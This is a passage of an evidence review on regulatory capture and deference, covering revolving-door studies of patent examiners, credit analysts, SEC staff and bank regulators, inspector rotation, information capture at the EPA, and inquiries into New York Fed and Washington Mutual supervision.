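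Patent examiners can earn more by becoming patent attorneys. An examiner with two years' experience earned roughly $75,000 to $104,000 in 2024, while a patent attorney could start on as much as $160,000. Junior examiners also have a lot of discretion. A supervisor must approve their decisions, but Tabakovic and Wollmann describe this approval as mostly a rubber stamp.

Patent examiners granted 13 to 18 percent more patents to the firms that later hired them. They also favoured other firms near their future employer, which Tabakovic and Wollmann treat as firms the examiners might have hoped to join. The table shows the increase in the grant rate in percentage points.

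| Firm that filed the application | With few controls | Allowing for examiner and firm (or city) averages |
|---|---|---|
| Later hired the examiner | 11.9 | 8.5 |
| Same ZIP code as the firm that did | 6.6 | 5.0 |
| Same city, different ZIP code | 2.0 | 2.3 |

The office assigns applications more or less randomly within each specialist group, so the examiners could not have produced this pattern by picking easy applications from firms they liked. The favour was also larger when the job market was stronger, averaging 7.4 points in years when private employers added few jobs and 16 points in years of strong growth.

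An examiner might instead have sought a job at a firm because its patent applications had impressed her. To test this, Tabakovic and Wollmann looked at where examiners had gone to university. Examiners tended to take jobs near their old university, and those who later left for a law firm had granted more patents to firms near that university. Examiners who stayed at the patent office showed no such pattern. Since the examiners chose their universities before they saw any applications, good applications can't have caused the preference for nearby firms.

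Tabakovic and Wollmann measured patent quality by how often later patents cited each one, and found that patents that examiners granted to future employers received 21 to 27 percent fewer citations. This suggests deference rather than warranted reliance, because if the examiners had good reason to trust these firms, the patents should have been at least as good as the other patents they granted.

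However, the drop in citations is larger than extra grants alone should produce. If an examiner grants 76 of a firm's applications instead of the usual 67, the nine extra patents make up about 12 percent of the total. Even if they were never cited, average citations per patent would fall by only about 12 percent. The citation estimates are imprecise enough to be compatible with a fall of that size, but the patents may also have been weaker for some other reason.

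Firms that later hired their patent examiner also seem to have obtained broader patents. Examiners usually make applicants narrow a patent by adding qualifying words to its claims, which define what it covers. The shortest independent claim grew by about 65 words on average, but by 11.5 to 13.9 fewer words for these firms. Tabakovic and Wollmann give this result less weight because the claims data contain errors they could not correct.

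None of this requires a secret deal. An examiner may simply avoid annoying someone she is about to ask for a job.

### Credit analysts

Analysts at credit-rating agencies often go to work for firms they have rated. *Revolving doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) used other agencies' ratings of the same firms as a benchmark. Before changing jobs, analysts inflated their future employers' ratings, but there was no evidence that they inflated other firms' ratings. According to Tabakovic and Wollmann, the inflation was modest, at about a tenth of a standard deviation.

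Judged by market measures of the firms' credit quality, analysts' ratings became less informative when the analysts were about to join the firms they rated. This makes it less likely that they gave higher ratings because they knew the firms better than rival analysts did, since extra knowledge should make ratings more informative.

*The Job Rating Game* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2019) points out that the prospect of a job could make analysts more accurate. It also quotes Barney Frank, a former member of Congress, who thought it contrary to human nature for an analyst to criticise a firm she hoped would hire her. In Kempf's *The job rating game* (2020), the prospect of a job apparently did improve accuracy among analysts of securitised debt, which packages many loans together. The investment banks that underwrote these securities hired accurate analysts more often.

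That finding supports the benign form of regulatory schooling, in which people learn the job well because industry will later pay for what they know. But according to ProMarket, Kempf also found that while departing analysts on average rated their future employers' securities about as well as other analysts did, their ratings of those securities got worse during their last year at Moody's. An employer can therefore reward an analyst for years of good work and still benefit from a few generous ratings just before the analyst leaves.

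### Lawyers who prosecute for the SEC

Many lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, leave for firms that defend companies against it. deHaan and colleagues traced the careers of 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about false accounts between 1990 and 2007, and found that about 31 percent later joined private law firms.

The researchers measured how much money the SEC collected, whether criminal proceedings accompanied the case, and whether the SEC charged the chief executive personally. A lawyer who wanted to please future employers might be lenient on all three. Counting wins would have shown little, because 93 percent of the cases ended in a settlement.

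Lawyers who left for law firms were no more lenient than the rest, and they collected more money in the cases that involved payments. Those who joined firms specialising in SEC defence had been tougher still. Moving from roughly the middle to the 75th percentile on the researchers' measure of specialisation was associated with:

- 28 percent more in damages;
- a 6.8 percent higher likelihood of criminal proceedings;
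- a 7.4 percent higher likelihood of charges against the chief executive, although this estimate was only marginally significant.

The firms with the most use for SEC experience hired the lawyers who had been most aggressive at the SEC, as the regulatory schooling theory predicts. The lawyers may have worked harder to impress those firms, or the firms may have picked the most able lawyers. deHaan and colleagues controlled for education and experience, and argue that the distinction matters little for policy. But it matters for the theory, because if firms only picked the most able lawyers, closing the revolving door wouldn't make anyone at the SEC work less hard.

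A few results pointed the other way. Criminal proceedings were relatively less likely when the lawyers who later left for specialist firms worked in Washington. Damages were lower when the defence firms had hired more former SEC lawyers, and lawyers in their last year charged fewer chief executives. But the researchers tested five such situations against three outcomes each, so chance alone would produce about one significant result on average.

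The study could not observe cases that the SEC investigated and then dropped, because the agency doesn't disclose them. Michael Smallberg of the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, told The New York Times that his organisation had found contacts between current and former staff long before cases reached litigation. The study also left out senior leaders. Cox and Thomas (2019), in *Revolving Elites*, consider the research on SEC staff inconclusive, and CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) says they are concerned about division heads, whose moves may expose the agency to cultural biases. A comparison of trial lawyers' cases could easily miss such cultural capture.

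### Bank regulators and regulatory schooling

For *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, a paper associated with the term "regulatory schooling", Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014) collected the online CVs of more than 35,000 current and former federal and state bank regulators. Cochrane (2014) notes that about 10 percent of them moved between regulator and industry each year, and that the flow had doubled since the financial crisis.

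Lucca and colleagues found that more people both joined and left bank regulatory agencies when enforcement was intense, although fewer left than joined. If banks used jobs to reward leniency, we might instead expect more regulators to leave when enforcement is slack. The researchers read their finding as evidence against an exchange of favours and for schooling, since strict enforcement makes knowledge of the rules more valuable to banks.

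Strict enforcement could also make a sympathetic official at the agency more valuable to banks, so the timing of departures doesn't show whether officials favor future employers. The study compares flows of people across states and periods, not decisions about particular banks. If an official is tough on 19 banks and easy on the twentieth, which later hires her, enforcement in her state will still look strict.

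Investors evidently expect firms to benefit from hiring regulators. *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators* (2017) found that financial firms' shares rose by an average of 0.6 percent, relative to their industry, when they announced such a hire. But the increase does not show whether investors expected the firm to gain knowledge or influence.

There is much less evidence for the harmful form of schooling, in which officials complicate rules to make their own knowledge scarcer. Testing for it would require linking officials' later jobs to the rules they wrote. The patent examiners, credit analysts and trial lawyers in these studies applied rules or criteria to individual cases, so their records can't show whether it happens.

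### Officials hired from the industry

An official who used to work in the industry may favour it even if she never plans to go back. *When Regulators Hire Industry Experts, Does That Sharpen Oversight — or Soften It?*, from the University of Texas' McCombs School of Business, reports that favouritism towards a former employer fades over time. It is based on *Conflicted Regulators* (Kubic, Toynbee and Silva, 2024), a working paper since accepted by *The Accounting Review*.

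Kubic and colleagues studied SEC accountants who review companies' financial statements. Most had come from the "Big Four" accounting firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC), which audit most public companies. A former Deloitte accountant might therefore review accounts that Deloitte had audited. The researchers obtained the work histories of more than 250 accountants through freedom-of-information requests and linked those histories to over 19,000 reviews.

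*Revolving Doors Weaken SEC Oversight*, from the McCombs School of Business, reports how often SEC review teams caught errors in financial statements that companies later had to correct. Teams with no connection to the auditor caught the error 32 percent of the time. Teams with a reviewer connected to the auditor caught it only 16 to 19 percent of the time, depending on team size. That is 40 to 50 percent less often, a larger gap than the 30 percent in the working paper.

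Connected reviewers asked fewer questions about the parts of the accounts that turned out to be wrong. When they did ask about those parts, their comments were less likely to lead to a correction. The effect was strongest in a reviewer's first three to five years at the SEC and then tapered off. It was also weaker among reviewers who had worked somewhere else between the accounting firm and the SEC.

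These reviewers had no evident financial reason to protect an old employer's client, and Toynbee suspects that the bias is subconscious. The laboratory experiments in which auditors identified with a client suggest a similar cause. But the sample includes only faulty accounts, which can make reasonable trust look misplaced. A former Deloitte accountant might ask fewer questions about Deloitte's clients because she knows its audits are usually sound. However, the pattern held for former employees of all four firms, and they can't all be right that their own firm is better than the other three.

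Shared training is harder to rule out. A reviewer who trained at Deloitte may overlook the same things as Deloitte's auditors, and this blind spot would also shrink as she learned the SEC's methods. She would then miss her old firm's mistakes because of a gap in her expertise, not out of favoritism. Blind spots don't as easily explain why connected reviewers also pushed back less on companies' replies.

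deHaan and colleagues found no systematic difference between SEC lawyers hired from private law firms and other SEC lawyers. That doesn't contradict the accounting result, because they compared the lawyers' cases in general, not cases in which a lawyer's former firm was on the other side.

### One employer or the whole industry

Most of these findings fit together if the hope of a job somewhere in the industry encourages skill, while a tie to a particular employer encourages leniency towards it. This would explain why the analysts Cornaggia and colleagues studied inflated ratings only for the firm they were about to join. It would also explain why Kempf's analysts, who were hired for their accuracy, became less accurate in their last year when rating a future employer. In Germany, the panel that enforced accounting standards let its senior regulators sit on company boards. *Does Industry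 Employment of Active Regulators Weaken Oversight?* found that companies became less likely to face enforcement after appointing one of these regulators, even though their accounts showed more warning signs.

The evidence on SEC lawyers supports only half of this reading. None of the 336 joined a law firm they had litigated against, so we can't tell from their records how they would have treated a specific future employer. Only four joined a firm that had defended a case alongside a firm they had opposed, and for three of the four, the two firms worked together only after the lawyer had left the SEC.

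The patent examiners fit this pattern less easily. Their leniency extended to firms that never hired them, so a "particular employer" has to include any firm an official could realistically hope to join. Examiners who later left also had a grant rate about 4.5 percentage points higher across all applicants than examiners who stayed. This may not reflect leniency towards the industry as a whole, because the patents they granted received 6 to 9 percent more citations than those their colleagues granted. Tabakovic and Wollmann suggest that these examiners may make better decisions overall, except about firms they might work for.

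Differences in discretion could also explain why examiners and SEC lawyers behaved differently. An examiner decides largely alone and few people look at each patent, while SEC lawyers work in teams on public court cases. Teamwork alone evidently doesn't prevent favours, since teams with one connected accountant still missed more errors. No study has compared favours to a likely employer under high and low scrutiny, so the two explanations are hard to separate.

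On either explanation, expertise alone doesn't prevent deference. The examiners and analysts were competent enough for the industry to hire them, but they were still more generous to their future employers than to other firms.

### Cooling-off periods

A cooling-off period bars an official from certain work for some time after a change of job. Many of these rules apply to officials who leave. Former SEC staff may not represent clients in a matter they worked on personally, and for two years they must file a statement when they appear before the agency in other matters. Robert Khuzami, a former head of enforcement, also faced a one-year ban on appearing before the SEC on behalf of his new law firm's clients. POGO's *Former SEC Enforcer Joins Major Law Firm* notes that he could still give advice behind the scenes.

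Such rules can reduce former officials' influence over old colleagues, but they hardly affect the temptation for officials to be lenient while in office, since the industry job remains available. Even a ban on taking the job has limited effect if it is short. If an examiner's new job pays $50,000 a year more and she expects to keep it for ten years, waiting a year costs her only a tenth of the gain.

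A longer ban on joining any firm whose work an official has judged would remove more of the reward for pleasing those firms. It would have made no difference to the SEC lawyers in the study, who already avoided taking jobs with their opponents, but it would shut patent examiners out of much of the profession they trained for. Barring examiners only from the firms they dealt with most would be less drastic, but would leave them a motive to please the others.

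Tabakovic and Wollmann warn that their results don't by themselves justify such restrictions, which could discourage talented people from becoming examiners and make those who join work less hard. deHaan and colleagues expect that the SEC would have to pay more or settle for weaker lawyers. Bank regulators already struggle to keep their most educated staff, and Seru told PBS that he and his co-authors consider this a bigger problem than the revolving door. The predicted harms are plausible, but none of these studies compared officials' decisions before and after a ban.

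In *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies*, Emery and Faccio examined the careers of 420,153 people in top corporate positions. They found that firms were more likely to win government contracts after appointing a regulator who had left an agency within the previous two years. They attribute this to the regulator's knowledge, but they also found that the simpler contracts were more likely to be renegotiated at extra cost to the government. A two-year cooling-off period would block the useful expertise along with whatever caused the extra costs, whether favours or something else.

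The case for a longer cooling-off period is stronger for officials coming from industry. In their first year at the SEC, accountants had only a 3 percent chance of being assigned a company their old firm had audited, which suggests the agency already tries to keep them apart. In the second year the chance rose to 25 percent, about what random assignment would produce if the Big Four had equal shares of the audits. The bias lasts several years after that. The American Accounting Association uses a five-year limit for reviewing work from a person's former institution.

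The SEC could extend its practice to five years and still hire from accounting firms. A former Deloitte accountant could review KPMG's clients while a former KPMG accountant reviewed Deloitte's, and both could use what they had learned in industry. Toynbee cautions that a fixed cut-off might be hard to apply with the SEC's limited staff. It would be even harder for a small body that recruits from only a few firms, as organisations that evaluate AI models may have to.

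## Comparisons of more and less expert inspectors and agencies

Comparing more and less expert overseers is the most direct field test of whether an expertise gap causes deference, but it has trouble separating deference from a failure to notice errors. An SEC accountant who doesn't flag an error made by her old firm, for example, may have seen it and kept quiet or may have missed it.

Suppose a factory has ten violations and two inspectors each report six. The first noticed only six, while the second noticed nine but dropped three when the manager objected, so only the second deferred. Training in how to spot fake payroll records might help the first inspector report eight, but the second might then notice all ten and still report six, because she needs protection from the manager. Inspection records usually contain only what inspectors wrote down, so researchers have to look for other signs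 of what they noticed.

### Training and experience

Short and colleagues also examined auditors' training in the factory audits that showed the effect of who pays. The average audit recorded 6.5 violations. Each additional in-house course taken by a team's best-trained member was associated with about 0.14 more violations, or about one more for every seven courses. The courses taught skills such as interpreting national labour law and detecting payroll manipulation.

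Training could make auditors better at finding violations or strengthen their sense of duty to report them. A graduate degree, which might also instil professional values, made no significant difference. This suggests that when less trained auditors left violations out of their reports, it was mainly because they hadn't noticed them, although only 13 percent of teams included anyone with such a degree.

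Auditors' findings also depend on what people will tell them. All-female audit teams recorded about 5 percent more violations than all-male teams, and mixed teams recorded about 7 percent more. Auditors told the researchers that most of the factory workers were women, who spoke more openly to female auditors.

Violations also rose with the years that the team's longest-serving member had spent at the auditing company, but by less each year. The estimates imply that the increase stops after roughly nine years. Government inspectors seem to follow the opposite pattern. Short and colleagues cite studies in which more experienced patent examiners and Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspectors were less strict.

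Macher, Mayo and Nickerson (2011) found in *Regulator Heterogeneity and Endogenous Efforts to Close the Information Asymmetry Gap* that the FDA actively works to narrow its expertise gap, whereas economic models usually assume the gap is fixed. Inspectors also differed considerably from one another, partly because of their training and experience.

Veteran inspectors may be less strict because of expertise rather than capture. Short and colleagues also draw on older work by Bardach and Kagan, who described new inspectors as nit-picking because they know too little about an industry to judge which violations are dangerous. In their account, new inspectors cite every violation, while veterans let harmless ones pass.

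A count of violations can't show whether a veteran inspector is using good judgment or has grown too friendly with the industry. If she reports only the five dangerous violations out of ten, she serves the public at least as well as a novice who reports nine but misses a blocked fire exit. The factory auditors had less room for such judgment because they marked each item on a common list as a violation or not, which may be why experience raised their counts.

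### Return visits to the same plant

A returning inspector knows a plant better than a newcomer does, but also knows its managers. Factory audits with a returning auditor had 4 percent fewer recorded violations, or about 6.2 instead of 6.5. The analysis controls for the number of earlier audits, so the drop isn't simply due to factories fixing problems over time. The drop is about as large as the gain from two training courses.

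Short and her co-authors present this result in *Monitoring the Monitors* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2014) as support for rotating auditors to prevent capture by long-term clients, but their study could not identify the cause. A returning auditor may defer to managers she has become friendly with, or she may look again where she found problems last time and overlook new ones, which would not be deference.

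Ball, Siemsen and Shah (2017), in *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?*, tested whether FDA inspections of medical-device plants predicted later product recalls. Recalls are a better measure than the number of violations. Ball explains in Cutting Tool Engineering's *UI study* that recalls are hard to manipulate, while an inspector may find fewer violations because the plant has improved. The sample covered 4,767 inspections and 2,863 recalls at 2,244 plants over seven years (DOTmed, 2017).

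An investigator's findings on her first visit to a plant predicted recalls well, but her findings on later visits were much less reliable. Citeline's *BFFs With FDA?* reports that the risk of a recall was 21 percent higher when the same investigator inspected a plant a second time, and 57 percent higher after her third inspection. The 57 percent figure is based on few cases. In their study's appendix, Ball and colleagues count 1,285 second visits but only 285 third or later ones.

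If the investigators had become equally lenient towards every plant they knew, their findings should still have predicted which plants were worse. The loss of predictive power suggests that they missed problems more or less at random or favoured some plants more than others, but the study can't show which.

The higher risk of recalls is a separate finding, because it appeared whatever result the investigator gave. Siemsen suggests that plants relax their standards once they know the investigator. Alternatively, the FDA might send the same person back to plants it is worried about, so that problems at the plants lead to the repeat visits. The researchers estimate that rotating investigators would prevent about 100 recalls a year, or 20 percent, but this assumes that the repeat visits cause the recalls.

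Rotating inspectors should help whether returning inspectors defer to the people they inspect or fail to notice problems, because a new inspector has no friendship to protect and no habit of looking in the same places. Rotation also need not waste much expertise, because the factory auditors' training and years of service were useful at any factory. A company could keep its experienced auditors and send them to different factories.

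### Two supervisors of the same bank

In the United States, a bank with a state charter has two supervisors, its state's banking department and either the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). Since the mid-1990s, the two supervisors have generally taken turns examining the smaller and healthier of these banks, with an examination every 12 or 18 months. The schedule determines which supervisor examines a bank next, so the bank can't choose the easier one in a bad year.

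*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) used this arrangement to compare the two supervisors from 1996 to 2010. Both supervisors follow the same rules and end each examination with a score from 1 (best) to 5, based on the bank's capital, assets, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk.

Federal examiners made 62 percent of the downgrades and 45 percent of the upgrades. They made 69 percent of the downgrades to a score of 3 or worse, which signals at least moderate concern. A typical bank's score therefore got worse after a federal examination and recovered somewhat after a state one. The gap between federal and state examiners was widest for the quality of management, where examiners have the most discretion.

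The true gap may be even larger, because Agarwal and colleagues found some signs that banks tidied up their accounts in the two quarters before federal examiners arrived. But federal examiners may have marked banks down partly because they expected state examiners to be too generous next time.

The banks' later history suggests that the federal examiners' lower ratings were more accurate. Without that history, the state examiners' higher ratings could be explained by better knowledge of the local banks. When the gap between a bank's past federal and state scores was one standard deviation larger, the bank was 40 percent more likely to become a "problem bank". Supervisors define a problem bank as one they score 4 or 5, so this is partly a case of past ratings predicting later ones. But states with more lenient examiners also had more bank failures, and the FDIC had to sell failed banks' assets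 there at larger discounts. Agarwal and colleagues caution that these comparisons between states don't prove that leniency caused the failures.

### Why the state examiners were more lenient

Agarwal and colleagues tested three explanations for the gap between state and federal scores. In their terms, "control" means that state officials want to protect the local economy, "confusion" means that the officials lack money or skill, and "corruption" includes capture by banks and the hope of a job at one. The researchers looked at which conditions went with a wider gap.

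| A difference of one standard deviation | Increase in the gap |
|---|---|
| Higher local unemployment | About 50% |
| Larger bank | About 30% |
| Fewer state examiners leaving for jobs in finance | About 25% |
| Slower growth in house prices | About 20% |
| Smaller share of the state banking department's budget spent on training examiners | About 10% |

The result for unemployment looks more like deference than failure to notice problems. Examiners don't lose their skill in a recession, and federal examiners face the same difficult loans. The number of examiners per bank had no systematic relation to leniency, which suggests that overstretched state departments don't explain the result either. If state examiners recognised a weak bank and spared it to save local jobs, they acted in the bank's interest, but for the sake of the town. That motive is not one of the three causes of deference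 set out at the start, and it is hard to separate from ordinary political representation.

The results for training support the knowledge explanation. Examiners were also stricter in states where more of them had over five years' experience. Ignorance doesn't always lead to leniency, but the researchers suggest that poorly trained examiners notice fewer warning signs about a bank and, when they find nothing wrong, give it a good score by default.

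The evidence against corruption is weaker than it looks. States with more convictions of officials for corruption did not have more lenient bank examiners, and states whose examiners often left for jobs in finance were stricter. Agarwal and colleagues use those departures both as a sign of the examiners' quality and as a test of the revolving door. The result suggests that states with more departures are not more lenient in general. But both this study and Lucca and colleagues' study of bank regulators' careers compare whole states, so they could miss leniency towards one future employer.

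Another possible cause is that state departments depend on fees from the banks, which pay in proportion to their assets, while the Federal Reserve and the FDIC charge nothing for these examinations. The gap was wider for large banks, which pay the most. Large banks also employ more people and are harder to understand, so this finding fits all three explanations.

Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues changed their explanation of the differences between states from one draft to the next. In the abstract of the first version (2012), they wrote that capture by industry and the characteristics of supervisory staff could explain some of the differences. A year later they reported no support for the corruption hypothesis. The published version, *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), attributes the inconsistency to differences in the agencies' design and incentives.

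### A supervisor that lost its staff

States differ in many ways besides the skill of their bank examiners, so a sudden loss of staff at one agency is a cleaner test. In 1983 the regional supervisor of savings banks in Texas and four nearby states moved its office from Little Rock, Arkansas, to Dallas. Most of the supervisory staff quit instead of moving.

Kandrac and Schlusche (2021), in *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking*, treated the move as a natural experiment because the condition of the savings banks had not prompted it. Examinations became less frequent, and savings banks in the region then took more risks than those elsewhere, growing faster and investing more in risky property ventures. Many later failed, but the 1986 collapse in oil prices hurt the same region, so the failures are harder to attribute to weak supervision than the earlier risk-taking is.

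This is strong evidence that losing supervisory capacity matters, but it provides little evidence about deference, because an examiner who never visits a bank can't give way to its managers. The agency lost people and experience at the same time, so the study can't show whether a full team of novices would have done better than a few veterans. The number of examiners clearly mattered here, even though it had no detectable effect in the comparison of states. Losing most of an office's staff is a much larger change than the usual difference between states.

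### Legislators who copy model bills

Officials who write rules can also depend on industry for knowledge. The American Legislative Exchange Council, a network of businesses and mostly conservative state legislators, drafts model bills that legislators can introduce as their own. In *Who Passes Business's "Model Bills"?*, Alexander Hertel-Fernandez (2014) compared these drafts with state bills to find out who copied them. Legislators relied on the drafts more in states where they had less time and fewer staff to develop policy themselves.

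A legislator without staff may copy a bill because she can't assess it, or because she agrees with it and has no one to write a better one. Conservative legislators were also more likely to use the drafts, which suggests agreement played a part. A legislator who shares the council's goals may be justified in relying on its drafts. She is deferring if she has reason to suspect that a clause serves the sponsors at her voters' expense and leaves it in anyway. If she never notices the clause, she isn't deferring, and more staff would help her catch it.

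### Information capture

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has far more technical staff than a state legislator, but it still hears mostly from industry when it sets limits on toxic air pollution. Wagner, Barnes and Peters (2011), in *Rulemaking in the Shade*, examined the agency's contacts with outside groups at each stage of these rules. Before the EPA published its proposals, industry had more than a hundred times as many informal contacts with it as public-interest groups did. Industry also sent roughly four-fifths of the formal comments on the proposals, and public-interest groups sent none on about half of the rules.

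These figures measure access, not influence. The EPA needs factories' data on their emissions and equipment to set a workable limit. Companies also have more money at stake in each rule than any one member of the public does. A well-run agency would therefore talk to industry more than to anyone else, but it wouldn't have to talk to industry almost exclusively.

Wendy Wagner had offered an explanation in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (2010). By "information capture" she means the use of excessive information, and the work of processing it, to gain control over a regulatory decision. American law encourages this. An agency must consider the comments it receives, and a court may overturn a rule if the agency ignored an important one. A company that wants to sue must first have raised its objection with the agency. Companies therefore have good reason to submit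 everything they might need, and almost nothing limits how much they send.

Large volumes of company filings can exclude other groups. If companies file 10,000 pages on a rule and each page takes two minutes to read, one person needs about eight weeks of full-time work to read them all. A company facing $10 million in costs can easily pay for that, but an environmental group with one lawyer and five open rules will probably skip some of them.

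An agency's staff can weigh accurate documents fairly and reach a conclusion that favours industry, because nobody sent them the evidence on the other side. This can happen even if no official is ignorant, friendly with industry or looking for a job there. It is closer to failing to notice missing evidence than to deferring. It resembles the experiments in which a judge heard from only one adviser, and there is no rival to supply the missing facts, as Milgrom and Roberts assumed there would be.

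More expertise would help the EPA's staff digest the material faster, but it would do little for the groups that have dropped out. Rotating the staff would not help either. Limiting the length of submissions, or using public money to fund a technical adviser for the other side, would address the problem more directly. However, a company might use a length limit as an excuse to leave out a test result the agency needed.

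## Inquiries into bank supervision

The EPA's staff mostly read what companies send them, but the largest American banks have resident examiners, supervisors stationed permanently inside the bank who can ask questions in person. Resident examiners work for public bodies such as the Federal Reserve Bank of New York (the New York Fed), one of the twelve regional banks that, with a board in Washington, form the Federal Reserve System. They meet the bank's managers, read its internal risk reports and compare notes with other supervisors, which the Federal Reserve calls "continuous monitoring".

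A bank must by law give an examiner the information she asks for. But she has to know what to ask for, and she relies on the bank's employees to find it, explain it and mention things she would not have thought of. Working inside the bank narrows the expertise gap, but the relationships she forms by seeing those employees every day could make her more lenient. This matters beyond banking because Anthropic has compared evaluators working inside AI companies with bank examiners.

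When a bank fails, inquiries try to establish what its examiners knew. Examiners who missed the problem lacked knowledge. Those who saw it lacked backing if their superiors would not let them act, or will if they could have acted but chose not to press the bank. Superiors who withhold backing may themselves be deferring to the bank.

### The Beim report

In 2009 the New York Fed's president, William Dudley, asked David Beim, a Columbia finance professor who had worked on Wall Street, to find out why the bank had failed to see the financial crisis coming. According to *Carmen Segarra's Secret Recordings from Inside New York Fed*, an article by the nonprofit news organisation ProPublica, Beim had eight senior staff and permission to ask anyone anything. They interviewed dozens of employees. Beim's report was supposed to stay secret, which probably made people more candid, but the commission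 investigating the crisis released it in 2011.

Beim concluded that examiners were afraid of making mistakes or contradicting their bosses. Their findings went through several layers of vetting, and compromise at each layer weakened the wording. Some employees believed that supervisors had shown "excessive deference to banks". One manager told Beim that he had seen "the capture set in" within three weeks of starting work. Senior officials asked Beim to delete that remark, but he refused.

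By Beim's account, officials noticed risks building up before the crisis and gave long presentations about them, but the meetings ended without anyone deciding what to do. He considered this a bigger problem than ignorance. He recommended hiring expert examiners who would speak up, even if this risked bringing in "disruptive personalities". He also said managers should rate their staff on their willingness to contradict them.

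People gave these opinions shortly after a disaster, when it is easy to remember having had doubts. Interviews also can't show how many of the softened findings were originally right, since a review that removes errors will make some reports milder too.

The most useful comparison in Beim's report is between "relationship managers", who were stationed inside the banks, and risk specialists, who usually came in for a particular examination. Risk teams complained that the relationship managers controlled access to the banks, and other examiners said the relationship managers were too deferential to bank management. Both groups worked for the same agency, which suggests that daily contact with the banks made the relationship managers more deferential. But the two groups were also competing for control of examinations, which gave the specialists a reason to criticise the relationship managers.

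### Carmen Segarra at Goldman Sachs

The New York Fed later began stationing specialists inside the banks too. One of them was Carmen Segarra, a lawyer with more than 13 years' experience helping banks comply with rules. She joined the New York Fed in October 2011 and worked inside Goldman Sachs, where she reported to both a specialist manager, Johnathon Kim, and the head of the Fed's team there, Michael Silva. Silva had helped Beim with his report but had never been an examiner. Segarra secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings and conversations before the New York Fed fired her in May 2012.

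Some of the recordings concern a deal with Banco Santander, a Spanish bank that needed to meet a new capital requirement. For a fee that Silva put at $40 million, Goldman agreed to hold some of Santander's shares in its Brazilian subsidiary for a few years and then return them. Silva thought the deal made Santander look healthier than it was, but he thought it was legal. The New York Fed's top lawyer had warned him against claiming powers the Fed didn't have.

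Segarra found a clause that seemed to require Goldman to get a "no objection" from the New York Fed. When a Goldman executive said at a meeting that the clause was only for Goldman's benefit, the examiners dropped the matter. Afterward, one of them worried that pressing too hard might discourage Goldman from disclosing such deals in future.

Goldman had to answer the examiners' questions, but the examiners still valued the information it volunteered. A legal right to information therefore reduces an overseer's dependence on a firm but does not end it. The New York Fed may have had no power to stop the deal, so letting it stand was not necessarily deference. Accepting the executive's reading of the clause without pursuing the matter looks more like deference.

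Segarra's main task was to find out whether Goldman had a firm-wide policy on conflicts of interest that met Federal Reserve guidance. One Goldman executive told examiners that there was no single policy, and another said that the bank had no definition of a conflict of interest. Segarra had to ask twice, and wait months, for the policies of Goldman's divisions. She and another examiner said that specialists assigned to other banks agreed that Goldman's policies fell short.

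Silva was considering telling Goldman that it had no conflict-of-interest policy when a colleague pointed out that the code of conduct on Goldman's website had a section on conflicts. Silva then pressed Segarra to say that Goldman had the basic pieces of a policy but had to improve it dramatically. She refused, though she said her superiors could overrule her after she submitted her findings. Silva fired her the following week.

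The team had a specialist who wrote such policies for a living, as well as Goldman's own statements, so it did not lack knowledge. Two compliance experts who had worked as bank examiners told ProPublica that the code of conduct would not meet the guidance. Goldman replied that it had long had a comprehensive approach to conflicts of interest and that Segarra was wrong. Silva was not asking Segarra to clear the bank, since even the wording he wanted would have been a serious criticism.

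Silva also does not seem to have adopted Goldman's view of the world. He told Segarra that he had lost the argument over Santander because his colleagues stopped taking him seriously when he insisted the deal was fraudulent. He expected to lose again over whether Goldman had a conflicts policy, because the New York Fed's lawyers had decided that it did, and he then did not back Segarra.

The New York Fed denied retaliating against Segarra and said it had fired her only for poor performance. In the recordings, she sometimes interrupts people, including her bosses, which supports some of the complaints about her manner. Kim praised her analysis but advised her to sound less certain and to say "definitely" only when others agreed. This advice was close to the culture Beim had criticised. Retaliation and poor performance can overlap as explanations for her dismissal, because an agency that values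 consensus will tend to rate a blunt examiner poorly.

Segarra sued in 2013 under a law that protects bank supervisors' employees who report a possible violation of a "law or regulation". The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York held in *Carmen Segarra v. Federal Reserve Bank of New York et al* (2014) that this phrase does not cover advisory guidance, and that refusing to change a finding is not the same as providing information. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit upheld the dismissal of her claims against three colleagues in *Segarra v. Federal Reserve Bank of N.Y* (2015), and of her claim against the New York Fed in a separate order, *Segarra v. Federal Reserve Bank* (2015).

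No court decided whether Segarra's finding was right or why she lost her job. Examiners often judge banks against guidance, but the law she sued under didn't protect an examiner who reported only that a bank had fallen short of that guidance.

### Washington Mutual

The Segarra case depended on the wording of one finding, but Senate investigators had several years of findings when they examined the supervision of Washington Mutual, whose collapse was the largest bank failure in American history. The bank's main supervisor was the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), the federal agency for savings banks. *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2011), the report by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, draws on subpoenaed examination reports and emails and on more than two dozen interviews.

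From 2004 to 2008, OTS examiners repeatedly found serious problems with the bank's lending, property appraisals and risk management. The bank kept promising to correct these problems but did not. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found that the OTS took no enforcement action to make the bank fix them until it was losing billions of dollars. The agency also resisted examinations by the FDIC, which insured the bank's deposits. The examiners understood the bank's problems, but their superiors, who had the power to act, were unwilling to back them.

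Money may have been one reason for the OTS's leniency. Washington Mutual was the largest institution it supervised, and the bank's fees equalled 12 to 15 percent of the agency's budget between 2005 and 2008, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Senate Subcommittee Holds Second Hearing on Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*. The Regulatory Review's *Report on Financial Crisis Singles Out the Office of Thrift Supervision* summarises a broader charge by Senate staff that the OTS had long promoted the interests of the institutions it regulated. If so, its leniency extended beyond Washington Mutual. That could mean its leaders shared the industry's outlook, but an agency funded by fees also has a reason to please every bank that pays them.

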